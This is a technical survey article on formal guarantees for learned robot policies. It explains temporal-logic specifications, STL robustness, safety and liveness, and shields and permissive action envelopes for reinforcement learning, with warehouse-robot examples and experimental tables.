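# Certified action bounds for learned robot policies under temporal-logic specifications

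## Temporal-logic rules and the actions they permit

A certified action bound is a limit on what a robot may do next, together with a proof or statistical argument that a robot obeying the limit will also obey a stated rule. Engineers want such bounds mainly for robots that run on machine learning, because nobody can tell from inspecting a trained controller what it will do in every situation. The rule, or specification, is usually a formula in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about behaviour over time, such as "the robot never enters the crossing while it is closed" or "the robot eventually delivers its parcel".

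### Policies, training and models

A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action from what it observes. An engineer can write one by hand, but a learned policy is usually a deep neural network, a function with a very large number of weights that are set by training. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the familiar weaknesses of such policies: they are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and hostile changes to their inputs can cause errors.

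Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. At each time step t, the policy observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the policy receives a numerical reward rₜ. A warehouse robot might get ten points for a parcel and lose a fraction of a point for every metre it drives. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of γᵗ·rₜ over all steps, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Early in training the actions are close to random, so the robot will try bad ones as well as good ones.

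The usual model of this loop is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for each state and action, the probability of reaching each possible next state. The training algorithm doesn't need these probabilities, since it can act and observe the results. A proof does require a description of what can happen, but the model used for it often omits the probabilities and lists only which states can follow which. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, treat this simpler model as a game between the robot and its surroundings (people, doors, other vehicles). Each player chooses its own actions, and the robot must satisfy its rule whichever available actions the surroundings choose.

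Such a model can be coarse, with "robot at the edge of the crossing" in place of exact coordinates, but it must err on the side of including too much. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) requires the model to be conservative, so that it covers everything the real system can do. Without such a model, provable safety is not possible, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

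### Three rules for one warehouse robot

A robot that carries parcels across a warehouse floor might have to stay off a crossing whenever it is closed, eventually deliver its parcel, and return to its charger within a time limit.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, can express the first two rules. Its smallest pieces are atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false in each state. Four will do here: *crossing* (the robot is on the crossing), *closed* (the crossing is closed), *delivered* and *charging*. As the robot moves about, it produces a sequence of sets of true propositions, for example {charging}, {}, {closed}, {crossing}, {delivered}, and so on without end. An LTL formula is true or false of such a sequence. Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators for time, and Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs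 (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give their standard meanings:

- X p ("next") holds at a position if p holds at the following position.
- p U q ("until") holds if q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position before that one.
- F p ("eventually") holds if p holds now or at some later position. It abbreviates *true* U p.
- G p ("always") holds if p holds now and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F¬p.

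The first two rules are then short:

G (closed → ¬crossing)

F delivered

The charging rule, G F charging, means that the robot will always charge again at some later point, so it charges infinitely often, but the gaps between visits may grow to any length. LTL can count steps with repeated "next" operators, but this makes formulas harder to read. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) notes that requiring *a* to hold for 100 steps takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

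Real shifts end, as do many other robot tasks. Finite-trace LTL, or LTLf, has the same syntax as LTL but interprets formulas over finite sequences, as *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) explains. F delivered now means delivery before the end of the sequence. G F charging, which requires endless returns to charging over infinite behaviour, now holds exactly when the robot is charging at the last step, because there are no later steps in which "eventually" could be satisfied. The meaning of "next" at the last step must also be defined. Suppose a rule requires the robot to be driving off in the step after every delivery, and the shift ends on a delivery. The rule fails under the *strong next* operator, since there is no next step, but holds under *weak next*. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for a proof-checking program, keeps the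 two as separate operators.

For the charging rule the natural language is signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. STL applies to real-valued signals such as position or speed, and its operators carry explicit time bounds. In place of atomic propositions it has predicates of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is some function of the state. Let d be the robot's distance from the charger in metres, and count the robot as charging when d is at most 2. Writing F≤20 for "at some moment within the next 20 minutes" and G≤30 for "at every moment of the next 30 minutes", the rule for the first half hour is

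G≤30 F≤20 (2 − d ≥ 0)

At every moment of the half hour, in other words, the robot must be at the charger then or within the following 20 minutes.

STL formulas also have a robustness value, which measures how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. Tumova and colleagues give the rules for computing it. A predicate has the value μ(x). "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over its time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum over its own.

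| Minute | Distance d (m) | Margin 2 − d | Best margin within the next 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 12.0 | −10.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 9.0 | −7.0 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 0.4 | not needed |
| 50 | 8.0 | −6.0 | not needed |

The last column is the value of the "eventually" part. For example, the window at minute 30 contains the margins −7.0, 0.4 and −6.0, and the largest is 0.4. "Always" takes the smallest entry of the column, so the robustness value is 0.4. If the robot had stopped 2.3 metres from the charger at minute 40, the value would have been −0.3 and the robot would have broken the rule. For a formula without negation, like this one, the value is non-negative exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. If the formula contains negation, a trajectory with a value of exactly zero may satisfy or violate it.

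The robustness value is useful as a margin of error. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* that any signal that stays closer to the original than this value satisfies the same formula. In the warehouse, an error of under 0.4 metres in every recorded position would not change the verdict. The value may understate the true distance to a violation but never overstates it. These guarantees hold when the predicates themselves measure distance. Writing 4 − 2d in place of 2 − d, for example, would double the robustness value without making the robot any safer.

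### Safety and liveness

The crossing rule and the delivery rule differ in a way that requires a different kind of proof for each. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions of safety and liveness still in use. It treats a property as the set of infinite state sequences that satisfy it. A property P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into an infinite sequence in P.

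The crossing rule is a safety property, because once the robot has stood on the closed crossing, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The delivery rule, F delivered, is a liveness property, because the robot can still satisfy it by delivering later, however long it has been idle. An observer who watches the robot for a finite time can therefore detect any violation of the crossing rule but not a violation of the delivery rule.

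Without a time limit, G F charging is a liveness property. Adding a 20-minute limit makes the rule a safety property, because a violation is detectable as soon as 20 minutes pass without a visit to the charger. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) attributed this shift to the progress of time. Because the clock cannot stop, a response due within a fixed period has many of the characteristics of safety. A designer who can justify a deadline for a task may therefore replace a harder kind of proof with an easier one, but the rule becomes stricter.

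Many rules combine safety and liveness. "The robot holds the parcel until delivery" forbids dropping the parcel before delivery, which is a safety property, and requires that delivery eventually happen, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of aisles still to cross.

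The definition of liveness allows the continuation to be any sequence of states, including one the robot could never carry out. A robot with a flat battery in a far aisle has not violated F delivered in the logical sense, even though it will deliver nothing. Ruling out such dead ends requires the model as well as the formula.

### The action envelope

An action envelope maps the robot's state, and any memory the specification requires, to the set of actions the robot may take. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) uses the term multi-strategy for nearly the same object and states the condition that makes it useful: any strategy that picks only allowed actions satisfies the specification. Wen and colleagues compute what they call an "operating envelope" and then give it to a learning algorithm. A shield is the component that enforces an envelope on a policy, and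 Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning.

An envelope must exclude actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge. For the warehouse robot, suppose that a warning light comes on ten seconds before the crossing closes and that the robot needs six seconds to get across. At the edge of the crossing, the envelope contains both "enter" and "wait" while the light is off and during the first four seconds of the warning. After that it contains only "wait". The memory here is the time since the light came on. If the model allowed the crossing to close with no warning, "enter" would never be in the envelope, because the crossing could close while the robot was on it. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether the robot may cross depends only on the model.

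In practice, the computed envelope of safe actions may be smaller than the true one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish safe actions from provably safe actions, which are a subset of them. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. A cautious model rules out some useful actions without invalidating the proof.

An envelope limits one choice at a time, whereas the set of behaviours that satisfy the specification consists of whole trajectories. For safety rules, *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) restates a known theorem: if the robot may make exactly those moves that keep it in states from which it can still win, meaning keep the rule whatever the surroundings do, then these moves capture every winning strategy. This kind of envelope does not guarantee delivery, however. Leaving the battery aside, waiting one more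 minute never makes delivery impossible, so an envelope that forbids only moves that make delivery impossible must always allow "wait". A robot that waits every time never delivers, so it violates the delivery rule even though the envelope allowed each of its choices.

### Enforcing a rule and rewarding it

Krasowski and colleagues sort the ways of holding a policy to an envelope by what happens to its actions:

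- Masking lets the policy choose only from the allowed actions.
- Projection changes a forbidden action into the nearest allowed one.
- Replacement substitutes some allowed action, for example from a simple backup controller, whether or not it resembles the original.

All of these stop a forbidden action before the robot carries it out, from the start of training. Another approach is to put the formula into the reward and let the policy learn to satisfy it. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) convert an LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress on the formula, and derive the reward from the automaton's accepting condition. For models with finitely many states, they prove that maximising this reward is, in the limit, equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfying the formula, and they compute that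 probability during training. Their method needs no model in advance, which is an advantage over an envelope. For continuous states, they report experiments but no proof.

The reward cannot rule out any action. If a short cut over the closed crossing is worth eight points and the penalty for it is five, the best-scoring policy takes the short cut. A large enough penalty changes which policy scores best, but the robot still has to incur the penalty to learn about it, and the trained network may still misbehave in situations that training never covered. According to *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, for any LTL objective with an infinite horizon, no finite amount of interaction guarantees that the learned policy is close to optimal.

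*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses the reward only for the task, such as saving energy or gathering information, and treats the STL formula as a hard constraint that the trajectory of every training episode must satisfy. In one example, a surveillance drone must keep returning to a charging station, which may be on a moving vehicle whose route is unknown. The paper assumes nothing about the reward, but it does assume that the robot can move in any direction up to a known top speed, that disturbances stay below a known bound, and that the moving target has a known top speed.

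*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of the same kind for uncertain transition probabilities. It defines a policy as safe if it satisfies an LTL formula with at least a set probability under the worst transition probabilities the model allows. The shield admits every safe policy and no others. Such a theorem covers all the admitted policies, so it holds for whichever one training produces, and the network's weights can change at every update. The robot's top speed, the ten seconds of warning at the crossing and the sensor that reports whether the crossing is closed must stay fixed while the policy is optimised, or the guarantee may no longer hold.

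## Proofs for rules that forbid: safe action sets on finite models

For a safety rule and a model with finitely many states, a computer can calculate the action envelope exactly. It searches for lost states, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the robot does. The envelope is the set of actions that keep the robot out of those states.

### From a formula to a game

The computation first turns the formula into an automaton that reads the robot's behaviour step by step and enters an error state as soon as it breaks the rule. Every safety formula has such an automaton, because every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The automaton for G (closed → ¬crossing) needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "error", and it moves to "error" when *closed* and *crossing* are both true. Other rules need more states. In a test problem of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot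 on a grid must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton has to count the steps.

The algorithm then pairs each state of the automaton with each state of the robot's model. Each pair records the physical situation and what the robot must remember to follow the rule. These pairs are the states of a game on a graph, where the robot chooses the next move in some states and its surroundings choose in others. The robot wins if the play never reaches an error state. Treating pedestrians and forklifts as an opponent covers everything the model allows them to do, even though real ones don't try to make the robot fail.

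Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, give a short algorithm for solving this game. It begins with the set W of all states other than error states and removes a state from W whenever one of two conditions holds:

- It is the robot's turn, and every available move leads out of W.
- It is the surroundings' turn, and at least one available move leads out of W.

Removing one state can make others removable, so the algorithm repeats until no more can be removed. The envelope allows the robot exactly those moves that stay inside W.

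### A robot approaching a closed crossing

Suppose the crossing stays closed. A robot drives towards it along an aisle, with d free cells between them. Its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step the robot picks a new speed w that differs from v by at most 1 and then moves w cells forward, so the state (d, v) becomes (d − w, w). If w is larger than d, the robot enters the crossing and breaks the rule. The surroundings cannot change here, so only the first of the two conditions matters.

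At the start, W contains every state with d ≥ 0. The first pass removes the states in which even the hardest braking takes the robot straight onto the crossing. From speed 2 the robot can slow down only to 1, so it needs at least one free cell. From speed 3 it can slow down only to 2, so it needs at least two free cells. The second pass removes only d = 2 at speed 3, because braking from there leads to d = 0 at speed 2, which the first pass removed. The third pass removes no states.

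| Speed v | Smallest d in W at the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If d can be anything from 0 to 20, the model has 84 states off the crossing, and the algorithm deletes four of them.

The final minimum distances, 0, 0, 1 and 3, follow the formula v(v − 1)/2. A new speed w is allowed only if the distance left after the move, d − w, is at least w(w − 1)/2. This is the same as requiring

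d ≥ w(w + 1)/2

The right-hand side equals w + (w − 1) + … + 1, the number of cells the robot covers if it moves at speed w now and then brakes as hard as it can. For new speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 0, 1, 3 and 6 cells.

At d = 4 and v = 2, the robot could choose 1, 2 or 3 as its new speed, but the envelope allows only 1 and 2. Speed 3 would not break the rule at once, since the robot would end the step one cell short of the crossing. But it would then have to move at least two cells in the next step, which would break the rule. A one-step check would therefore wrongly accept speed 3.

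At d = 6 and v = 2, the envelope allows all three speeds. If the policy picks 3, the envelope then allows only one speed at each step, first 2, then 1, then 0, and the robot stops directly in front of the crossing. If wheels could slip, the model would also need moves for the environment, and the minimum distances would be larger.

### When the surroundings have a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which the second condition also matters. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. In the model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The automaton tracks how long the valve has been in its current setting, and combining it with the model gives a game with 602 states.

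The solution contains limits that the formula does not state. The controller must not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres. When the level is low, the valve must stay open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds of full outflow would remove three litres. These worst-case flows may never occur in a real tank, but the model allows them.

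The construction must also define what happens if the tank does something the model excludes, such as losing five litres in a second. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won for the controller from then on. They need this convention because no controller can guarantee anything in an arbitrary environment. However, it means the computed envelope allows every action after such an event, so an engineer who wants the robot to stop when the model turns out to be wrong must add that behaviour separately.

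### Why the envelope is neither too large nor too small

The proof that the envelope is safe uses W as an invariant. In every state in W where it is the robot's turn, at least one action stays in W, since otherwise the algorithm would have removed that state. When it is the surroundings' turn, all their moves stay in W. A robot that starts in W and takes only allowed actions, however it chooses among them, therefore never reaches an error state or runs out of allowed actions.

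To show that the envelope forbids nothing unnecessarily, we go through the removed states in the order of their removal. The surroundings can force an error immediately from the first ones, and from each later one they can force the play into a state that the algorithm removed earlier. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) describes such a set, called an attractor, in layers according to how many steps a player needs to force a visit to the target states. That number never exceeds the number of states in the game. In the crossing example, the state d = 2 at speed 3 is in the second layer because the rule violation is two steps away. A robot that leaves W can avoid an error only if the surroundings happen to cooperate.

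Bernet and colleagues compare strategies by the sets of behaviours they allow, where a strategy may leave several moves open in the same state. They call a strategy permissive if it allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy could do. A memoryless strategy looks only at the current state. Wen and colleagues also require the permissive strategy itself to win, and they call it maximally permissive if it includes every winning strategy, with or without memory. In a safety game, "stay in W" is maximally permissive.

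Bernet and colleagues proved that any game with a maximally permissive strategy is in effect a safety game. The delivery rule is not a safety rule, so it has no such strategy. An envelope that includes every way of delivering late also allows the robot to wait forever.

Keeping as many moves open as possible has practical benefits even without a learned policy. Bernet and colleagues mention that a controller needs other correct moves when a temporary fault prevents some of its usual choices. They also mention that an engineer can add requirements later more easily if the first version of the controller still allows the behaviours that satisfy them.

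### Learning inside the envelope

Wen and colleagues used a permissive strategy, which they call an "operating envelope", to separate the rule from the reward. They add the envelope's memory, if it needs any, to the game's state and delete every move the envelope forbids. They then run reinforcement learning in the remaining game, without needing to know the reward function in advance.

Every run of the smaller game corresponds to a run that the envelope allows in the original game, and all such runs satisfy the formula, so any policy for the smaller game is correct.

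The quality of the resulting policy depends on how much the deletion removed. If the envelope is maximally permissive, it includes all the runs of every correct policy, so every correct policy survives the deletion, including the one with the highest return. Wen and colleagues measure a policy by its return against the worst behaviour of the environment. Their learning algorithm, maximin-Q, estimates this value for each state and action, and under common conditions its estimates converge to the true values. They prove that the whole procedure then yields the best correct policy. Convergence holds only in the limit of training, so a policy taken from a short training run may be poor, but it will still obey the rule.

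The theorem covers formulas of the form φ₀ ∧ G φ₁, where φ₀ and φ₁ refer only to the present and the next step. The crossing rule has this form. For these formulas, the time needed to compute a maximally permissive strategy grows linearly with the number of moves in the game and the size of the formula.

In the first experiment, two robots take turns on a square grid. One represents the surroundings and must move to a neighbouring cell each turn. The other, which the policy controls, may move or stay but must never share a cell with the first. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it ends its move diagonally next to the other robot, but must learn this by trial and error. Wen and colleagues ran the procedure on a laptop.

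| Grid | Computing the envelope (s) | Learning (s) | Learning iterations | States left in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.10 | 4.28 | 90,000 | 120 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.21 | 16.35 | 320,000 | 432 |
| 5 × 5 | 2.20 | 43.12 | 850,000 | 1,120 |
| 6 × 6 | 19.40 | 88.69 | 1,810,000 | 2,400 |
| 8 × 8 | 30.29 | 305.77 | 6,050,000 | 7,840 |
| 10 × 10 | 300.00 | 771.73 | 15,620,000 | 19,440 |

One can check the smallest case by hand. Two robots can occupy different cells of a 3-by-3 grid in 72 ways, and all 72 are safe when it is the controlled robot's turn. On the other robot's turn, only 48 are safe, because in the remaining 24 the robots are neighbours and the other robot could cause a collision immediately. The envelope therefore only forbids the controlled robot from ending a move directly beside the other robot.

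For the 4-by-4 grid, Wen and colleagues also checked that the learned policy was the best possible. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a robot that needs k steps to reach a diagonal position can earn at most γᵏ/(1 − γ), which is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learned values converged to exactly these numbers. In two further examples, they added rules that require visits to certain cells, and the guarantee of finding the best policy no longer held.

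### What the computation costs

From the smallest grid to the largest, the number of surviving states grew 162-fold and the time to compute the envelope grew 3,000-fold. The formula grew too, since it has a clause for every cell. Three hundred seconds is still modest for a computation that runs only once, before training starts, but a 10-by-10 grid with two robots represents a very small warehouse.

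*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* gives a running time for the deletion on the order of the number of moves in the game. A program can achieve this by counting each state's surviving moves and updating the count after every removal. Programs can also avoid listing states one by one. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016), an overview of a contest for such software, describes implementations that store whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of a true-or-false function.

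The difficulty is the size of the game, because the automaton that checks a formula can be much larger than the formula itself. Wen and colleagues give the worst-case time for safety formulas as doubly exponential, the same as for all of LTL. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds four billion at n = 5. Rules like "stay off the closed crossing" come nowhere near this worst case, but a rule that refers to many events in the distant past might come close.

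The model can also be too large for the computer to handle, even when the formula is simple. If one robot can be in 100 places, ten robots can be in 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations of places, without counting speeds or parcels. A designer therefore usually has to use a coarser model, which gives a smaller envelope.

### From supervisory control to shields

Control engineers had developed the same idea for factories in the 1980s. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham described a plant by the sequences of events it can produce, such as "part accepted" or "machine breakdown". A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them. For example, it can prevent a machine from starting but not from breaking down.

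A set of event sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. If the desired set is not controllable, Ramadge and Wonham look for the largest controllable set inside it. There is always exactly one, because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. Ramadge and Wonham call the result "minimally restrictive" in their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) and compute it by repeated removal, as in the deletion algorithm. If the model of the plant has m states and the model of the desired behaviour has n, the procedure ends after at most m·n rounds.

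Ramadge and Wonham's best-known example is a five-room maze with a cat and a mouse. Only one of the animals can use each door, and only in one direction. The supervisor can open and shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The combined model has 25 states, but the supervisor that solves the problem needs only two. While both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. Once the cat leaves, the mouse must stay in its room while the cat roams the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat must stay in its room, and the mouse may enter only rooms from which it can get back. Ramadge and Wonham remark that the animals could stand for autonomous vehicles in an automated factory.

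Ramadge and Wonham also looked for ways to avoid the growth in the number of states. One way is to compute a supervisor for each rule separately and allow an event only if all the supervisors enable it. They proved that, for pure safety rules, this gives the same result as treating all the rules at once. The result only partly carries over to robots, because a supervisor in their theory may disable everything it controls and let the plant stand idle, whereas a vehicle at speed 3 has to take some action in the next step. If one rule allows only "steer left" and another only "steer right", the two envelopes have no action in common, and the designer must solve a single game for both rules together.

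Meanwhile, computer scientists studied how to synthesize programs from logical formulas, mostly without reference to this work. In 2002, Bernet and colleagues drew on both fields when they brought the engineers' search for the most permissive controller into the theory of infinite games. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) later set out a formal connection between the two fields.

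Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to learned policies that use neural networks. They say the method of Wen and colleagues does not work with function approximation, where learned values are stored in something like a neural network instead of a table. They also separated the model used for the proof from the environment in which the policy learns. The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends only on the rule and on a coarse model of whatever is relevant to that rule.

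In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The policy was a neural network that received the car's position and heading. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall, and the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In another experiment, a network played the submarine game *Seaquest* from images of the screen, while the shield used only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board. The shielded network never broke either of the two rules about surfacing, and it scored about as well as the unshielded one.

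A correct shield prevents all violations in a simulator that behaves as the model says, so the absence of crashes confirms the theorem and the programming but is not evidence about a real car. The new findings are that a very coarse model was enough for these rules and that the shield did not slow learning.

A shield that replaces forbidden actions, instead of masking them, also works with a policy that has already been trained without the shield. If the policy is still learning, the designer can either punish the forbidden action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. The second option does not discourage the policy from proposing forbidden actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either option, since even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy never chooses an unsafe action.

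The policy can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best route. The versions with one action or with punishment were just as safe but took longer routes.

They also prove two results about how a shield affects the policy. First, a learning algorithm that converges in an ordinary Markov decision process also converges with a shield, provided that the policy can observe the shield's internal state and that the rule for replacing actions does not change over time. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it forbids, there is some environment, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in which that action would lead to a violation with non-zero probability, whatever the policy did later. The action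 may be harmless in the real environment, in which case the shield would need a more precise model to allow it.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions one at a time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a Python tool for computing and applying shields, and lists extensions to robots that only partly observe their state and to systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. It also describes a method that replaces the fixed backup action with a planner that accounts for both safety and task progress. For groups of robots, researchers have split one central shield into local shields, one for each robot. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports simulations in which some combinations of local shields prevented every collision while the agents still reached many of their targets.

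The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues for uncertain transition probabilities have a property similar to that of W, which never runs out of moves. A policy that has complied with the shield so far can continue to comply, whichever of the possible probabilities are true. Shields can also be used for more than rules that forbid. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and Raha, 2025) applies them to finished policies that must also satisfy liveness properties, and lets the operator adjust how strongly the shield intervenes during operation.

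## Proofs for tasks that must eventually be completed

An envelope that forbids moves can keep a robot off a closed crossing, but it cannot make the robot deliver a parcel, because waiting one more step never breaks the delivery rule.

### A game in which waiting pays

The problem gets worse when the reward favours delay, as Wen and colleagues show with a two-state game. In the first state, the robot can either wait or move to the goal, which the rule requires it to reach eventually. The robot receives a reward of 10 for every step in the first state, including the step in which it leaves, and no reward at the goal.

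Suppose the robot stays at the goal once it gets there and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that waits k steps before leaving has a return of 100·(1 − 0.9ᵏ⁺¹). This is 10 if it leaves at once, about 69 if it waits ten steps and 99.5 if it waits fifty. Only a robot that never leaves earns the full 100, and that robot breaks the rule. Wen and colleagues conclude that no policy with finite memory is optimal among those that obey the rule. With this reward, infinite memory doesn't help either, because any policy that leaves at some step does worse than one that leaves a step later.

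The game also has no maximally permissive strategy, since a strategy that includes every finite wait must also allow the robot to wait forever.

Permissive strategies, which need only include every memoryless winning strategy, do exist. One forbids waiting, and another uses one bit of memory to allow a single wait. A designer could also allow two waits or fifty, and the requirement to include the memoryless strategies doesn't determine how many to allow.

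Whether a maximally permissive strategy exists depends on the model as well as the formula. One exists exactly when the formula expresses a "reactive safety" property, meaning one that is equivalent to a safety property given what the robot and its surroundings can do. For example, if the robot rides on a conveyor that always ends at the delivery point, F delivered cannot fail, so the envelope can allow every action. An algorithm can check whether a formula qualifies, but it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

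### Deadline counters

One remedy is to replace "eventually" with a deadline. The designer adds a counter to the state that records the robot's moves since it last completed the task, and requires the counter to stay below some number n. This is a safety rule, so the deletion algorithm can compute an envelope that includes every policy that meets the deadline. All these policies also satisfy the original rule.

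Wen and colleagues tested the idea on their 3-by-3 grid, with the same reward for diagonal positions and the same discount factor of 0.9, so no return can exceed 10. They added a rule that the controlled robot must keep returning to one of two opposite corners.

| Envelope | Return | Learning time (s) | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless permissive strategy | 5.74 | 9.87 | 200,000 |
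| Counter limit 4 | 8.09 | 9.70 | 190,000 |
| Counter limit 6 | 8.87 | 16.00 | 330,000 |
| Counter limit 8 | 9.24 | 27.34 | 550,000 |
| Counter limit 10 | 9.46 | 41.54 | 830,000 |
| Counter limit 14 | 9.70 | 83.88 | 1,720,000 |
| Counter limit 20 | 9.86 | 275.88 | 5,340,000 |

For every limit n in the table, the return equals 10 − 0.9ⁿ/(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is what a robot earns if it gives up exactly one reward in every n moves. The memoryless strategy fits the same formula with n = 2, so the robot gives up every second reward. Learning with this strategy also took at least as long as learning with a limit of 4.

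Each extension of the deadline adds less to the return than the one before. Extending it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.40 but makes learning take more than six times as long. Learning slows because the counter splits each state of the game into as many as n copies, and the algorithm has to learn values for all of them. If the return keeps following this pattern, a deadline of 23 would bring it within one per cent of the ceiling.

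In a finite game where the robot can force the visit by its own moves, it never needs more moves than the game has states, so that number can serve as a deadline. A deadline fails when the task depends on the surroundings, for example when the only route to the delivery point leads over the crossing and the model lets the crossing stay closed for any finite time. The robot then cannot guarantee delivery within any fixed number of moves, but it can guarantee eventual delivery if the crossing always opens again.

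Another grid experiment uses this kind of conditional rule. The controlled robot must keep visiting two opposite corners if the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. In principle, the rule should barely lower the return, because the robot can follow the best unrestricted policy for any length of time before it starts visiting the corners. On the 4-by-4 grid, however, the learned returns were lower than without the rule. Wen and colleagues attribute the loss to the permissive strategy, which excludes some correct policies.

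### Strategy templates

A strategy template keeps the open-ended "eventually" and describes a large set of correct policies by conditions on individual moves. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* uses three kinds of condition:

- The robot must never take an *unsafe* move.
- It may take a *co-live* move only finitely many times.
- A *live group* is a set of moves. If the robot is infinitely often in a state where a move of the group starts, it must take moves of the group infinitely often.

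Suppose a robot at a junction can wait, enter a side aisle, or drive to dock C or dock D. If it enters the side aisle, whether it reaches dock D or has to turn back depends on other traffic. The robot must visit a dock again and again, so the template puts "drive to C" and "drive to D" into a live group and leaves the other moves free. The robot may wait a thousand times between two visits, as long as it eventually drives to a dock again. If a second rule requires the robot to eventually stop entering the side aisle, the template marks that move as co-live.

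The algorithm collects these conditions while it solves the game, and in the worst case it takes no longer than the standard algorithm for solving the game alone. A program can then very quickly turn the template into one policy by deleting all unsafe and co-live moves and letting the robot alternate between the remaining moves in each state.

A learned policy is harder to keep to a template. A shield can block an unsafe move, but it cannot establish from a finite record of behaviour that the robot has neglected a live group, because the robot may still take one of the group's moves later. The designer therefore has to restrict the policy more strongly. Forcing a live move at every hundredth visit to the junction would work, but it reintroduces a deadline. The designer could instead give the live moves a total probability of at least one per cent at every visit. If the robot keeps returning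 to the junction, it will then take live moves infinitely often with probability 1, but with no fixed limit on the delay.

Templates also leave out some correct policies. Suppose dock C is permanently closed, so the live group contains only "drive to D". A robot could try the side aisle first and drive to D directly only after having to turn back. This policy always reaches the dock. But if the traffic lets the robot through every time, it never uses the direct route, which violates the live-group condition. The formula itself trivially describes all correct policies, and earlier researchers devised templates that do so too. According to the paper, those templates are more complicated, take more computation, and rule out many joint solutions when a designer combines several rules.

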